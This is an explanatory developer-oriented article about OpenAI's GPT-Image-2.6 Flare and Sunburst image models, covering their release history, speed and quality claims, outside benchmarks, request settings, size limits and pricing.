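# GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst: OpenAI's Image Models for Developers

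## What OpenAI released and what came before it

GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst are AI models that make and edit pictures from written instructions. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released them on 4 November 2026 for developers, who call them from their own software as gpt-image-2.6-flare and gpt-image-2.6-sunburst. Flare is the faster of the two. OpenAI intends Sunburst for detailed pictures and for work that goes through several rounds of editing.

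Flare and Sunburst are part of a larger release, Images 2.6, which OpenAI announced for ChatGPT, Codex and its API (application programming interface) in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). In ChatGPT, users describe a picture in conversation and get it back in the same window. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, they can ask for artwork for the software they are building. The API lets developers' programs send requests to OpenAI's models and receive results, and is where OpenAI offers the choice between Flare and Sunburst.

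The short entry for 4 November in OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to the API, lists the two identifiers and four additions: an adjustable "complexity" setting, output as SVG files (drawings stored as shapes instead of pixels), output as animated GIFs, and editing guided by marks that the user places on the picture. Editing with marks also works with supported models of the previous version, 2.5.

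### How a request works

An image model is a program that has learned from a very large number of pictures and texts to produce a new picture that fits a description. Models in this family also accept pictures as input, so they can edit existing ones. The models run only on OpenAI's computers. A developer's program reaches them over the internet at one of two addresses, one for creating pictures and one for editing them.

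*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (Willison, 2026) gives a simple example of a request to gpt-image-2.5-sunburst, the direct predecessor of the current Sunburst. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, typed a single command containing the instruction "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully", the web address of a line chart, and the model's identifier. A small script turned these into a request and sent it. Other settings, described in OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, include the picture's size, its quality and whether its background should be transparent. If the developer leaves out the quality setting, the system picks a level itself.

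OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, its report on that version's safety tests, describes checks before and after a picture is generated. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's rules and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A second model, which handles both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the image model, and checks the finished picture before anyone receives it. If either model finds a violation, the user gets no picture.

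Willison got back the line chart, now with a cartoon raccoon in glasses and a white lab coat sitting in front of it, chin in hand, holding a clipboard. The model also added a desk, a mug, some printed charts and a stack of three books, none of which the instruction mentioned. Willison showed one result, so the example shows how the parts fit together but is little evidence of how good the model is.

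The program receives an ordinary image file, such as a PNG, JPEG or WebP, which it can save or display. If the user wants another change, OpenAI advises sending the returned image back in a new request, with one new instruction and a reminder of what must stay the same. A long editing session in an app built on these models is therefore a series of such requests, and an unwanted change in one can carry into the next.

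OpenAI counts and bills both text and images in tokens. In text, a token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. An image also amounts to some number of tokens, whether the developer sends it or the model produces it. OpenAI charges different rates for text input, image input and image output, and the rates in its *Flagship models* price table are the same for Flare and Sunburst.

The second term is latency, the time between sending a request and receiving the finished image. It matters most when a person is waiting to see whether an idea worked. OpenAI says Flare can take as little as six seconds at low quality, but the September guide for version 2.5 warns that latency varies with the prompt, reference images, dimensions and quality setting, and advises developers to time their own workloads.

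### From one model to a pair

The GPT-Image series reached developers in April 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* recounts that OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT earlier that year, where it quickly went viral, and then offered the same technology through the API as gpt-image-1. OpenAI released gpt-image-1-mini, a cheaper variant of that model, in October, and the next full version, gpt-image-1.5, in December. It was therefore already selling a lighter model alongside a heavier one before Flare and Sunburst.

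OpenAI went back to a single model for the next generation, releasing gpt-image-2 on 21 April 2026. *Introducing gpt-image-2* recommended it both for production work through the API and for making visual assets inside Codex. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-Image-2*, describes it as a model for "fast, high-quality image generation and editing". Developers who wanted more speed or higher quality could only adjust the settings. OpenAI kept developing the model over the summer and added transparent backgrounds as a preview in August.

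OpenAI introduced the split between Flare and Sunburst with version 2.5 on 8 September 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes Flare as the default choice for most applications, such as social-media content, visual search and high-volume generation. Sunburst is for "premium visual workflows" such as advertising campaigns and polished product pictures, where the user needs tighter control between edits and can accept longer generation times. OpenAI presented Flare as bringing ChatGPT's improvements to the API, but did not say which of the two models, if either, ChatGPT itself runs.

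In the prompting guide for 2.5, OpenAI describes the relationship between the two more directly, calling Flare the "small model", optimized for speed, and Sunburst the "base model", optimized for quality. A small model usually has fewer parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and needs less computation for each result. Researchers often use "base model" for a model that has had only its first, general round of training, but OpenAI contrasts it with "small" here, so it probably means that Sunburst is the full-sized version. OpenAI gives no parameter count for either model, so developers can't tell how much larger Sunburst is.

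OpenAI's September statements about Flare's quality do not quite agree. The announcement says 2.5 Flare delivers higher-quality images than gpt-image-2 at half the latency. The guide describes Flare's quality as "comparable" to gpt-image-2's, and only Sunburst's as higher. It advises developers already satisfied with gpt-image-2 to try Flare and see whether it saves time while keeping acceptable quality, and those disappointed by gpt-image-2 on a complex task to start with Sunburst. The guide is probably the safer basis for deciding whether to switch, since OpenAI wrote it for people who would soon test the claim themselves.

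Version 2.6 arrived eight weeks after 2.5, which had come twenty weeks after gpt-image-2. The names Flare and Sunburst carried over, but OpenAI's changelog entry for 2.6 doesn't repeat the "small" and "base" labels OpenAI used for 2.5. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* (2026), a software directory's summary of OpenAI's model page, describes the models only by purpose: Flare is for interactive work, where a person tries a prompt, looks at the result and tries again, and Sunburst is for detailed compositions. TrustList is a weak source, since it also reports that OpenAI publishes no latency figures for either model, overlooking the six-second figure in the announcement. Neither it nor the changelog contradicts the older labels, though. It is reasonable to guess that 2.6 Flare is a smaller network than 2.6 Sunburst, but the only direct support is OpenAI's labels for 2.5.

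Developers can use the 2.5 models through both the Images API, which only makes and edits pictures, and the Responses API, OpenAI's general interface, in which a language model holds a conversation and can call an image model as a tool. For 2.6, the changelog lists only the two Images API addresses, and TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model page marks the Responses API as unsupported. A developer whose chatbot draws pictures during a conversation may therefore have a reason to stay with 2.5 for now.

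### How many images people make

In September OpenAI said people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. In November the figure was 4 billion, or about 570 million a day. If the two figures measure the same thing, use grew by at most a third in eight weeks.

The two totals may not measure quite the same thing. The September total covered ChatGPT Images and the GPT-Image models in the API, while the November total covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API. If OpenAI left Codex out the first time, some of the increase comes only from counting more products. Neither announcement separates the API from ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the totals how many images were made through developers' own products. The 4 billion figure also can't reflect the popularity of version 2.6, because OpenAI published it on the day of the release, when practically all the images counted must have come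 from earlier models.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the models' design and training

OpenAI has published very little about how these models work. The system card for 2.5 has a section on data and training, but it doesn't describe the network's architecture or give its size. The page for gpt-image-2 covers only what the model accepts and returns.

OpenAI's most informative description of this family's design is of an older, lesser model. *GPT Image 1 mini* describes that model as "a natively multimodal language model" that takes text and images and produces images. Many image generators work by diffusion. They start with random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture emerges, usually with a separate component to interpret the prompt. A natively multimodal language model handles words and pictures within one network, which would help explain why this family copes with long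 instructions and with legible text inside images. It is unknown whether Flare and Sunburst still have that design. Billing by the token would fit it, but any kind of model can be billed that way.

A test in the 2.5 system card gives a second hint. To check whether the image models had dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking, OpenAI gave them questions written for language models, told them to draw a picture showing their working and a final answer, and graded the answer. OpenAI evidently thought an image model might be able to reason through such questions. The card gives no scores, only OpenAI's conclusion that neither model reached its "High" risk threshold in either field, so the test is weak evidence of what the models know and even weaker evidence of how OpenAI built them.

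OpenAI says a little more about training data, though only in general terms. The 2.5 models were trained on publicly available information from the internet, material from OpenAI's partnerships with other organisations, and data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI filters the data to reduce personal information, and uses automatic classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of harmful and sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors. In this section, OpenAI names no dataset or partner and gives no quantities, so an artist could not use it to find out whether a particular body of work was in the training set.

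All of this describes version 2.5. In the changelog entry for 2.6, OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the November models from scratch or trained the September ones further. Further training is more plausible because the releases were eight weeks apart, but that is weak evidence, since companies often work on several versions at once.

### Which older models still work

The 2.5 models remain available. Neither was on OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns as of 18 November 2026, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* page, which tracks when software loses support, listed both as active with no end date on 26 November.

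| Model | In the API since | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-1 | April 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-image-1-mini | 6 October 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | 16 December 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
| gpt-image-2 | 21 April 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
| gpt-image-2.5-flare and gpt-image-2.5-sunburst | 8 September 2026 | None set |
| gpt-image-2.6-flare and gpt-image-2.6-sunburst | 4 November 2026 | None set |

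On 10 November, six days after releasing 2.6, OpenAI announced that it would retire gpt-image-2, which will have lasted less than ten months. Users have three months to move, compared with six for gpt-image-1.5. Three months is the minimum notice OpenAI promises for image models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. The same minimum would apply to the 2.5 pair if OpenAI decided to retire it.

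In the meantime, a developer who wants stable results can request a fixed version of a model. OpenAI's model page, *GPT Image 2.5 Flare*, lists an undated identifier and a dated one, gpt-image-2.5-flare-2026-09-08, which ties requests to the model as it stood on that day. Pinning a version protects against unannounced changes but not against a shutdown, since the dated version of gpt-image-2 shuts down on the same day as the undated one. OpenAI recommends the 2.6 models as the replacement for gpt-image-2 and leaves out the 2.5 pair, which suggests that it expects developers to move to 2.6 eventually.

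## How Flare and Sunburst differ in speed and quality

At the launch of 2.6, OpenAI gave a speed in seconds only for Flare, which it said can generate images "in as little as six seconds" at low quality. OpenAI recommends Sunburst for more detail and steadier edits at medium and high quality. Because these statements cover different quality settings, developers can't use them to work out how much longer Sunburst takes to make the same image, or how much worse Flare's version would look.

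Six seconds is also a best case. OpenAI says Flare can take "as little as" that at low quality, but not how many requests finish that quickly. Dimensions and reference images affect the wait too, as probably does the complexity setting introduced with 2.6, which according to TrustList trades detail against speed. The figure is most useful as a minimum, because developers can assume that Flare will rarely return an image in much less time. That is fast enough for a person who submits a prompt and waits, but too slow for a tool that redraws the image as its user types.

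For version 2.5, OpenAI was more open about the trade-off between the two models, saying that Sunburst took longer but offered "an extra level of precision". Its developer documentation recommended Sunburst where precise editing matters most and Flare for everyday pictures, and Simon Willison concluded from this that Sunburst was the stronger model. OpenAI did not say how much slower or more precise Sunburst was.

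Precision here mostly means changing only what the user asked to change. Suppose a designer has a photograph of a perfume bottle on marble and asks for sand instead. A precise edit replaces the marble and keeps the label's lettering, the cap's shape and the camera angle. A less precise edit also adds the sand but slightly redraws the label, and after five or six rounds the bottle may no longer match the one on sale.

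Even on this point, the models don't differ sharply. In a customer comment that OpenAI published with version 2.5, Axultan Alimkulov, head of product at Higgsfield AI, was most impressed by how well Flare understands "what not to change". OpenAI chose the comment, and Alimkulov didn't compare Flare with any other model, so it doesn't show whether Flare edits as steadily as Sunburst. But it suggests that Flare's edits were already good enough for at least one company working in film and advertising.

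OpenAI's prompting guide for version 2.5 shows what each model produced from more than a dozen identical prompts, so readers can compare that version's pictures by eye. The prompts include a fishing-boat portrait, a diagram of a coffee machine, a streetwear advertisement and a bakery logo. Most of the examples use medium quality, with high quality for diagrams full of small labels. OpenAI selected the pictures and, apart from the logo, generally shows one per model, so a visible difference between two of them could be due to chance. The guide does not list generation times beside the pictures.

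### What "50% faster" could mean

OpenAI says that "Images 2.6 generates images 50% faster than before." It makes this claim about the release as a whole, before introducing Flare and Sunburst, and doesn't say that each API model is 50% faster than its predecessor.

This matters most for Sunburst. In September, OpenAI also began by claiming a speed gain for the whole release, but further down it attributed a similar gain to Flare and described Sunburst as slower. Someone who read only the opening could have bought Sunburst for its speed. The gain in the November sentence may likewise come mostly from Flare or ChatGPT, or Sunburst may have sped up just as much.

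OpenAI also doesn't say what "before" refers to. It probably means Images 2.5, the version people were using the day before. Images 2.0 is less likely but possible, because OpenAI measured its progress against 2.0 in September. In that case, much of the gain reported in November would be the same gain reported in September. OpenAI doesn't give the quality setting or picture size either, or say whether the 50% is an average, a typical case or the best result in its tests.

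A claim that a model is 50% faster can mean two things. It can mean that latency falls by 50%, so a picture that took 12 seconds takes 6. It can also mean that the model does one and a half times as much in the same time, so the same picture takes 8 seconds (12 divided by 1.5), and latency falls by a third. In this second sense, halving the latency would make the model 100% faster.

| Job | Before | If latency halves | If the rate rises by half |
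|---|---|---|---|
| One quick picture | 12 seconds | 6 seconds | 8 seconds |
| One slow picture | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1,000 quick pictures, one after another | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

A person waiting for one quick picture would hardly notice the two-second difference, but it adds more than half an hour per thousand pictures for a shop that regenerates its catalogue overnight.

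Taken literally, "50% faster" describes a rate, which favours the 8-second reading. But companies often use "faster" loosely to mean a percentage cut in waiting time, and OpenAI had spoken of latency two months earlier, so 6 seconds is also plausible. It is safer to plan on a one-third cut, though even that assumes the claim applies to the model and settings in question.

The six-second figure does not show whether the rate has risen by half or the latency has halved. OpenAI has not said how long 2.5 Flare took at low quality, the only setting for which it gives a time, so nobody can compare the two versions there. The 12 seconds above is only an example. The latency has halved if 2.5 Flare did need 12 seconds, but if it needed 9, the rate has risen by half.

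### Why the September and November gains can't be multiplied

In September OpenAI said it had reduced latency "by up to 50%" compared with Images 2.0. If a picture that took 24 seconds with Images 2.0 in the spring got the full reduction, it would have taken 12 seconds with 2.5. It would now take 6 seconds, a quarter of the original time, if "50% faster" means half the time, or 8 seconds, a third of the original time, if it means 1.5 times the speed.

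That sum is valid only if both gains apply to the same picture, which "up to" does not guarantee. Suppose a new picture and an edit each took 24 seconds under Images 2.0. If version 2.5 halved the time only for new pictures and version 2.6 halved it only for edits, each release would have cut latency by up to 50%, but both jobs would now take 12 seconds rather than the 6 that the sum gives. OpenAI dropped "up to" in November but did not say that the new gain holds for every kind of request, so the two gains could also have applied to different picture sizes or quality levels.

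What people ask the models to make probably changed between the spring and November, as templates, sketches and now animations arrived. If OpenAI averaged over whatever its users were making, its two percentages cover different mixtures of work, and multiplying them doesn't give the speed-up for either mixture.

The complexity setting makes it even harder to compare the speed of versions 2.5 and 2.6. Only 2.6 has the setting, so a tester must first decide which level is equivalent to 2.5. Version 2.6 might be much faster at a low level but no faster at a high one. OpenAI does not say which level, if any, it used for the 50% figure.

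### What others have measured

Outside evidence on speed exists for version 2.5. On 11 September the testing firm Artificial Analysis posted that the 2.5 models had taken the top two places in its Image Arena, a ranking of image models, while generating pictures "in less than half the time" of gpt-image-2. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026) reproduces the post. If the result is right, OpenAI's "up to 50%" understated the gain, at least on the prompts and settings the firm used. The post gives no times in seconds and does not separate Flare's speed from Sunburst's, although OpenAI had said that Sunburst takes longer.

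A test by Segmind helps explain where some of the speed came from. Segmind offers Flare to customers, so it has an interest in good results, but anyone with access to the models can check its published token counts. Segmind's *GPT Image 2.5 API* compares how many output tokens gpt-image-2 and version 2.5 used for pictures of the same size at the same quality setting. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the count fell from 1,760 to 443 at medium quality and from 7,028 to 1,760 at high quality. The reduction was almost exactly fourfold at every size tested above low quality, up to 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, where the count fell from 13,346 to 3,340.

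Fewer tokens should generally mean less computation and a shorter wait. The tester found that latency "moved even harder" than the token count and called the advertised cut of up to 50% conservative. This agrees with Artificial Analysis on the direction of the change and suggests a larger one. But these are one tester's results, and timings taken through a reseller's service may be slower or faster than those from a direct connection to OpenAI.

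Segmind's counts also show that the same quality label can stand for different numbers of tokens. A "high" square picture uses 1,760 tokens in 2.5 and 7,028 in gpt-image-2, whose "medium" picture also uses 1,760. Part of a speed gain measured at "high" can therefore come from the lower token count. The newer picture is not necessarily worse, because the 2.5 models led Artificial Analysis's ranking in the same week. OpenAI had probably found a way to get as good a picture or a better one from fewer tokens.

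At low quality, both generations used the same 200 tokens for the square picture, which Segmind's tester took to be a fixed minimum. Any speed-up at that level must therefore have come from faster processing. OpenAI's six-second figure for 2.6 Flare is also for low quality. If the new version keeps the same minimum, developers who work at medium or high quality could see a quite different improvement from those who work at low quality.

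Image size does not reliably predict speed either. In the same test, version 2.5 used 1,376 tokens for a high-quality landscape image of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels, fewer than for a square image of 1,024 by 1,024, even though the landscape image has 50% more pixels. If waiting time depends on token count, the larger image may finish first. OpenAI warns that a faster result on one workload does not establish a fixed improvement on another, and differences in token count may be one reason.

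No comparable evidence has surfaced for version 2.6, whether timings by a named tester or scores for Flare or Sunburst in a blind comparison. TrustList looked for a dated independent test just after the release and found none. The results for 2.5 make it more plausible that OpenAI's November claim is at least partly true, but they can't confirm the size of the gain or show whether the new Sunburst shares it.

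Arena, a public website where people vote between the results of anonymous models, is the best-known place where a quality score might appear. It uses the votes to calculate Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess. A model gains points by winning comparisons, and gains more for beating a strong opponent. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings report from a Chinese technology news site, says that Seedream 5.5 entered the image board in 11th place in the week of 23 to 29 November. The new model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, ranked highest among Chinese models with 1,296 points, so a place in the top ten that week took a score of about 1,300.

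Small gaps in score on such a board mean little. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its comparisons, so a 20-point lead gives 53% and a 100-point lead gives 64%. IT之家 treats scores within the margin of error as ties, and new models have wide margins because they have fewer votes. On the board for general language models that week, one of Google's newer models had 4,255 votes and a margin of ±10 points, while an older Anthropic model had 84,109 votes and a margin of ±3. Arena lists a model only after it has received a certain number of votes, but 2.6 Flare's early rank could still move by several places without any change in the model.

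Even with precise scores, two models with the same score could suit quite different jobs. Voters compare finished pictures, so the score doesn't reflect Flare's faster generation. They also judge a single result, so the score doesn't measure whether a face or a label would stay intact through six rounds of changes. Preserving such details is the main reason to choose Sunburst despite its longer wait.

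Microsoft's MAI Image 2.6 and its faster variant, MAI Image 2.6 Flash, are easy to confuse with GPT-Image-2.6 and Flare, but their scores do not apply to OpenAI's models. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* reports second place on Arena for both generating and editing images, and second place for generating and first for editing on Artificial Analysis. It also reports that Flash generates images "2.8x faster" than gpt-image-2 at medium quality.

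Microsoft's speed claim is more specific than OpenAI's in that it names both the rival model and its quality setting, but it doesn't establish whether Flash is faster than Flare. If "2.8x faster" means 2.8 times as fast, Flash would take 10 seconds to make an image that took gpt-image-2 28 seconds. For the same image, 2.5 Flare would take 14 seconds based on OpenAI's September figure, or less than 14 based on Artificial Analysis's finding, and 2.6 Flare might take even less time. The estimates for Flash and Flare overlap, and nobody has published a side-by-side test of the two models.

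### How OpenAI advises choosing between them

Developers have to make their own measurements because so few have been published. OpenAI's prompting guide describes a procedure for this. The guide was written for version 2.5, so the model names and some details are out of date for 2.6, but the order of the steps doesn't depend on the version.

The developer first saves a baseline of real prompts and reference images, the settings in use, and the pictures the current model makes from them. OpenAI wants the baseline to include hard cases, such as faces, exact wording, product shapes and difficult edits. A test of easy landscapes would probably show no difference between Flare and Sunburst, and the developer would learn about problems with faces from customers.

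The next step is to run the same collection through one candidate, keeping the prompt, reference images, dimensions and file format unchanged. Developers start with Flare if gpt-image-2 was already good enough or if speed is the priority in a new project, and with Sunburst if quality is the harder requirement. OpenAI also advises choosing a specific quality level and keeping it fixed. The automatic setting might choose different levels for the two models, so differences in the results could come from the setting as well as the model.

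A developer choosing between Flare and Sunburst checks quality before speed. The developer looks at whether the model followed the instructions, spelled the text correctly, kept people and products recognisable and left the rest of the picture unchanged. Repeating requests shows how much the results vary. A developer who started with Flare then checks whether it also saves time. One who started with Sunburst and found it good enough tries Flare with the same inputs, and switches only if Flare also meets the requirements and is faster.

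The reason for this order is that rejected pictures count too. OpenAI tells developers to record failures and retries and to work out the cost of each *accepted* image, and the same can be done for time. As an invented example, if Flare needs 6 seconds per picture and 60% are usable, a usable picture takes 6 / 0.6 = 10 seconds on average. If Sunburst needs 15 seconds and 90% are usable, a usable picture takes 15 / 0.9 = 16.7 seconds. Flare is still faster, but its lead shrinks from 2.5 times as fast to about 1.7 times.

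If a person spends 10 seconds checking each result, the average time per usable picture becomes 16 / 0.6 = 26.7 seconds for Flare and 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 seconds for Sunburst, which is nearly a tie. If only half of Flare's pictures were usable, its average would rise to 32 seconds and Sunburst would be faster. Flare's speed therefore helps most when nearly every picture is usable or nobody checks them individually, and much less in a studio where an art director reviews every picture.

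Reliability matters more in long editing sessions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Flare makes an edit without disturbing anything else 90% of the time and Sunburst does so 97% of the time. After five edits in a row, the chance that the picture is still undamaged is 59% (0.9⁵) for Flare and 86% (0.97⁵) for Sunburst. A team that tested only single edits could easily miss this difference, so OpenAI tells developers to test the complete sequence of edits as well as the individual steps.

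After choosing a model, the developer adjusts one setting at a time, raising quality if the pictures fall short and lowering it if they pass easily. OpenAI advises measuring slow responses as well as typical ones, since an app that usually answers in 8 seconds but sometimes takes 40 will feel unreliable even if its average is good. It also cautions that the same quality label may not produce the same quality or response time on both models. Comparing the models at the same label is therefore a sensible start, but the final choice depends on how they compare when each uses the lowest setting that produces acceptable pictures. For some jobs, Sunburst at a low setting might beat Flare at a high one on both speed and quality, which developers can find out only by testing.

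OpenAI recommends moving a small share of traffic to the new model first and keeping the old one available in case of problems. It also tells developers to check prices instead of assuming that the faster model is cheaper, and Flare and Sunburst have the same rates per token.

When a developer applies the procedure to 2.6, the complexity setting is another thing to hold constant in the first comparison. A team already on a 2.5 model would do well to change the version before the tier, moving from 2.5 Sunburst to 2.6 Sunburst and then trying 2.6 Flare, so that it can tell which change made the difference. Teams still on gpt-image-2 can generate and time new baseline images, the first step of the procedure, only until that model shuts down in February.

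## Settings and the cost of an image

A fair comparison of Flare and Sunburst requires using the same settings for both. Each setting is a named field in the request. OpenAI's simplest code samples fill in only the model and the prompt, leaving the rest at their defaults. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* and *Image generation*, the company's general guide to making images through the API, give the values that version 2.6 accepts.

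| Field | Values in version 2.6 | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| model | gpt-image-2.6-flare or gpt-image-2.6-sunburst | Which model makes the picture |
| prompt | Free text | What the picture should show |
| quality | auto (default), low, medium, high, xhigh, max | How much visual detail the model can draw |
| complexity | low, medium, high (default) | How much the model plans before it draws |
| size | auto, or a width and height such as 1536x864 | The dimensions in pixels |
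| background | auto (default), opaque, transparent | Whether the area around the subject is see-through |
| output_format | png (default), jpeg, webp, and for some requests svg or gif | The type of file |
| n | A whole number (default 1) | How many pictures to make |

Flare and Sunburst accept the same values for each setting, so a developer can switch between them by changing one word. Most code samples in the general guide still use 2.5 Sunburst, the September model, so anyone who copies one will get that model unless they change the identifier.

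In the prompting guide, OpenAI calls 2.6 Flare "the smaller model" and 2.6 Sunburst "the base model", the same labels it used for version 2.5.

OpenAI limits prompts for its GPT image models to 32,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 English words. It says that short phrases, full paragraphs, tags and structured lists can all express the same request, and advises developers to choose whichever is easiest to read and update. It also recommends putting quotation marks around any wording that must appear in the picture, and spelling out unusual names letter by letter.

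Developers can leave quality, size and background on "auto", and the system will choose values to suit the prompt. This is convenient for someone making a single picture but less so for a business with a budget, because two prompts that differ by a few words could get different quality levels and therefore different prices.

### Quality and complexity

The quality setting controls fine detail, such as the texture of cloth or the sharpness of small lettering. OpenAI suggests low quality for quick drafts. Most examples in its 2.6 guide use medium, but those for slides and diagrams with a lot of small text use high.

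Version 2.5 added the two highest levels, xhigh and max, which changed what the older names meant. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, notes that 2.5 covers the same range of token counts as gpt-image-2 but divides it into five steps instead of three, so that "max" is the new "high". This fits the fourfold drop in tokens at "high" in Segmind's test. Developers who changed models but kept the same label were therefore requesting a cheaper grade of image, even if the newer model made better use of its tokens.

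OpenAI defines complexity as the computation spent planning the image, "independently of rendering quality". TrustList describes the setting as a trade between detail and speed, which is misleading because the quality setting controls detail. For example, a picture can have a well-planned layout but blurred lettering.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a one-sentence prompt for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. Sunburst made one picture at each complexity level, all at medium quality and 1,024 by 1,536 pixels. At low complexity it put a crown on the trophy. At medium it decorated the cup with a laurel wreath and added crests to the shirts. Both pictures had a large banner in front of the team. At high complexity the banner was in the stands, with the players in the foreground.

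The third layout sounds better thought out, but one picture per level is weak evidence, because the same prompt sent three times at the same level would also produce three different trophies. To show that the complexity level changed the banner's position, OpenAI would have needed to make perhaps twenty pictures at each level and count how often the banner appeared in each position.

OpenAI recommends low complexity for focused edits, such as changing a background or a sign, and higher complexity for dense text, complicated layouts and pictures that need specific relationships between objects. It warns that higher complexity can take longer and "introduce unwanted changes". It doesn't explain what causes these changes, but a plausible reason is that a model that replans the whole picture has more chances to alter parts that were already right.

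OpenAI also says that higher complexity may make little visible difference when the prompt already fixes the layout, text and style. Even a crowded poster may need less planning than the football scene if the prompt specifies the position of every element, because the football scene's one-sentence description left almost everything open.

Both models default to high complexity if the developer leaves the field out, for edits as well as new pictures. OpenAI advises against starting at that level for small changes, so for an app that mostly makes small edits, setting complexity to low is probably the first change to try.

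OpenAI tells developers moving from version 2.5 to 2.6 to leave complexity at its default of high, the top setting, in their first test. Developers who time the new model this way may underestimate how fast it could be on simple jobs at a lower setting.

### A simple prompt and a crowded one

An edit to a photograph of a brick shopfront might use the instruction "Change the sign in the door from OPEN to CLOSED. Keep everything else the same." This requires almost no planning, so low complexity is the natural choice. Medium or high quality makes more sense than low, because the model redraws the whole picture and a low quality setting could soften the brickwork and the goods in the window.

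OpenAI's guide includes a crowded prompt for a biology diagram titled "Cellular Respiration at a Glance". The diagram must show three stages (glycolysis, the Krebs cycle and the electron transport chain), connect them with arrows, and label eight molecules, including pyruvate, NADH and FADH2. The model chooses where to place all of these. OpenAI made the diagram at high quality and probably at high complexity, since most of its examples omit the complexity setting.

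From OpenAI's definitions, the two requests should go wrong in different ways:

| Setting | Shop sign | Biology diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quality too low | Soft brickwork, fuzzy goods in the window | Labels too blurred to read |
| Complexity too low | Little risk | Crowded labels, arrows that cross or miss their targets |
| Complexity too high | A longer wait, perhaps changes outside the sign | A longer wait |

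These are expectations, not test results, but they can help a developer decide which setting to change. If the arrows are right but the small "2" in FADH2 is illegible, the developer should raise quality and leave complexity alone. If the text is crisp but oxygen points to the wrong stage, raising quality will only make the mistake sharper. More planning might fix it, but if the model hasn't learned where oxygen enters the process, the developer has to specify that in the prompt. OpenAI tells developers to check the facts in a diagram as well as its appearance.

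### Which sizes the models accept

Three common sizes are 1024x1024 (square), 1536x1024 (landscape) and 1024x1536 (portrait). Developers can also ask for a size of their own, as long as it meets four conditions that OpenAI gives for Flare and Sunburst:

- The width and height must both be multiples of 16.
- Neither may exceed 3,840 pixels.
- The longer side may be at most three times the shorter.
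- The picture must contain between 655,360 and 8,294,400 pixels in all.

The size 1536x864, which OpenAI uses for a presentation slide, is valid. Both sides are multiples of 16 (96 × 16 and 54 × 16), the longer side is 1.78 times the shorter, and the total is 1,327,104 pixels. The common video size 1920x1080 is invalid because 1,080 is not a multiple of 16.

| Size | Longer side ÷ shorter | Total pixels | Result |
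|---|---|---|---|
| 1536x864 | 1.78 | 1,327,104 | Valid |
| 1920x1080 | 1.78 | 2,073,600 | Invalid: 1,080 is not a multiple of 16 |
| 512x512 | 1 | 262,144 | Invalid: too few pixels |
| 3200x1024 | 3.13 | 3,276,800 | Invalid: too elongated |
| 4000x1600 | 2.5 | 6,400,000 | Invalid: one side is over 3,840 |
| 3840x2160 | 1.78 | 8,294,400 | Valid, exactly at the upper limit |

The size 1920x1080 isn't valid, although other standard screen sizes, such as 1280x720 and 2560x1440, are. A developer who needs 1920x1080 can request 1920x1088 and crop eight rows of pixels, or request 2560x1440 and shrink the result. The pixel limit also prevents a square image from using the full 3,840 pixels on each side. The largest square is 2880x2880, which is exactly the limit of 8,294,400 pixels.

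These limits are the same as for gpt-image-2. OpenAI calls sizes above 2560x1440 "experimental" for version 2.5 but not for 2.6. That suggests OpenAI is more confident in large images from the new models, although it doesn't say what it improved. Animated GIFs have separate size rules, which allow frames as small as 512x512, a size too small for still images.

### Backgrounds, file formats and optional fields

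A transparent background lets a developer place a logo or product on any colour. The output format must be PNG or WebP, because JPEG can't store transparency. OpenAI recommends asking for an isolated subject in the prompt as well as setting the background field, then checking the file's alpha channel, which records how see-through each pixel is. Image editors show transparency as a grey checkerboard, and a model trained on many such screenshots may paint a checkerboard instead of making the background transparent.

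The output_format field defaults to PNG. JPEG is faster, so OpenAI advises using it where waiting time matters. For JPEG and WebP, the output_compression field sets how strongly to compress the file, on a scale from 0 to 100. The choice among these three formats probably doesn't affect the price, because OpenAI has a cost calculator and its only inputs are model, quality and size. The output_format field also covers SVG drawings and animated GIFs, which have their own restrictions.

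A few other fields matter mainly to people building products. Developers can use the partial_images field to request up to three unfinished versions to show users while they wait for the final image. Fewer arrive if the final image is ready early. OpenAI recommends sending a safety_identifier, a scrambled code of up to 128 characters that distinguishes end users without revealing their names or email addresses.

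OpenAI tells developers to omit the input_fidelity field from 2.6 edits. With some earlier models, that field controlled how closely the output followed the images sent with a request, so code carried over from gpt-image-1.5 may need it removed.

### Prices and the cost formula

OpenAI's rates for the two 2.6 models are the ones it charged for version 2.5 and gpt-image-2.

| Dollars per million tokens | Standard rate | Cached rate |
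|---|---|---|
| Text input (the prompt) | $5 | $1.25 |
| Image input (pictures sent with the request) | $8 | $2 |
| Image output (the picture returned) | $30 | None |

Leaving caching aside, the cost of a request in dollars is

**cost = (5 × text input tokens + 8 × image input tokens + 30 × image output tokens) ÷ 1,000,000**

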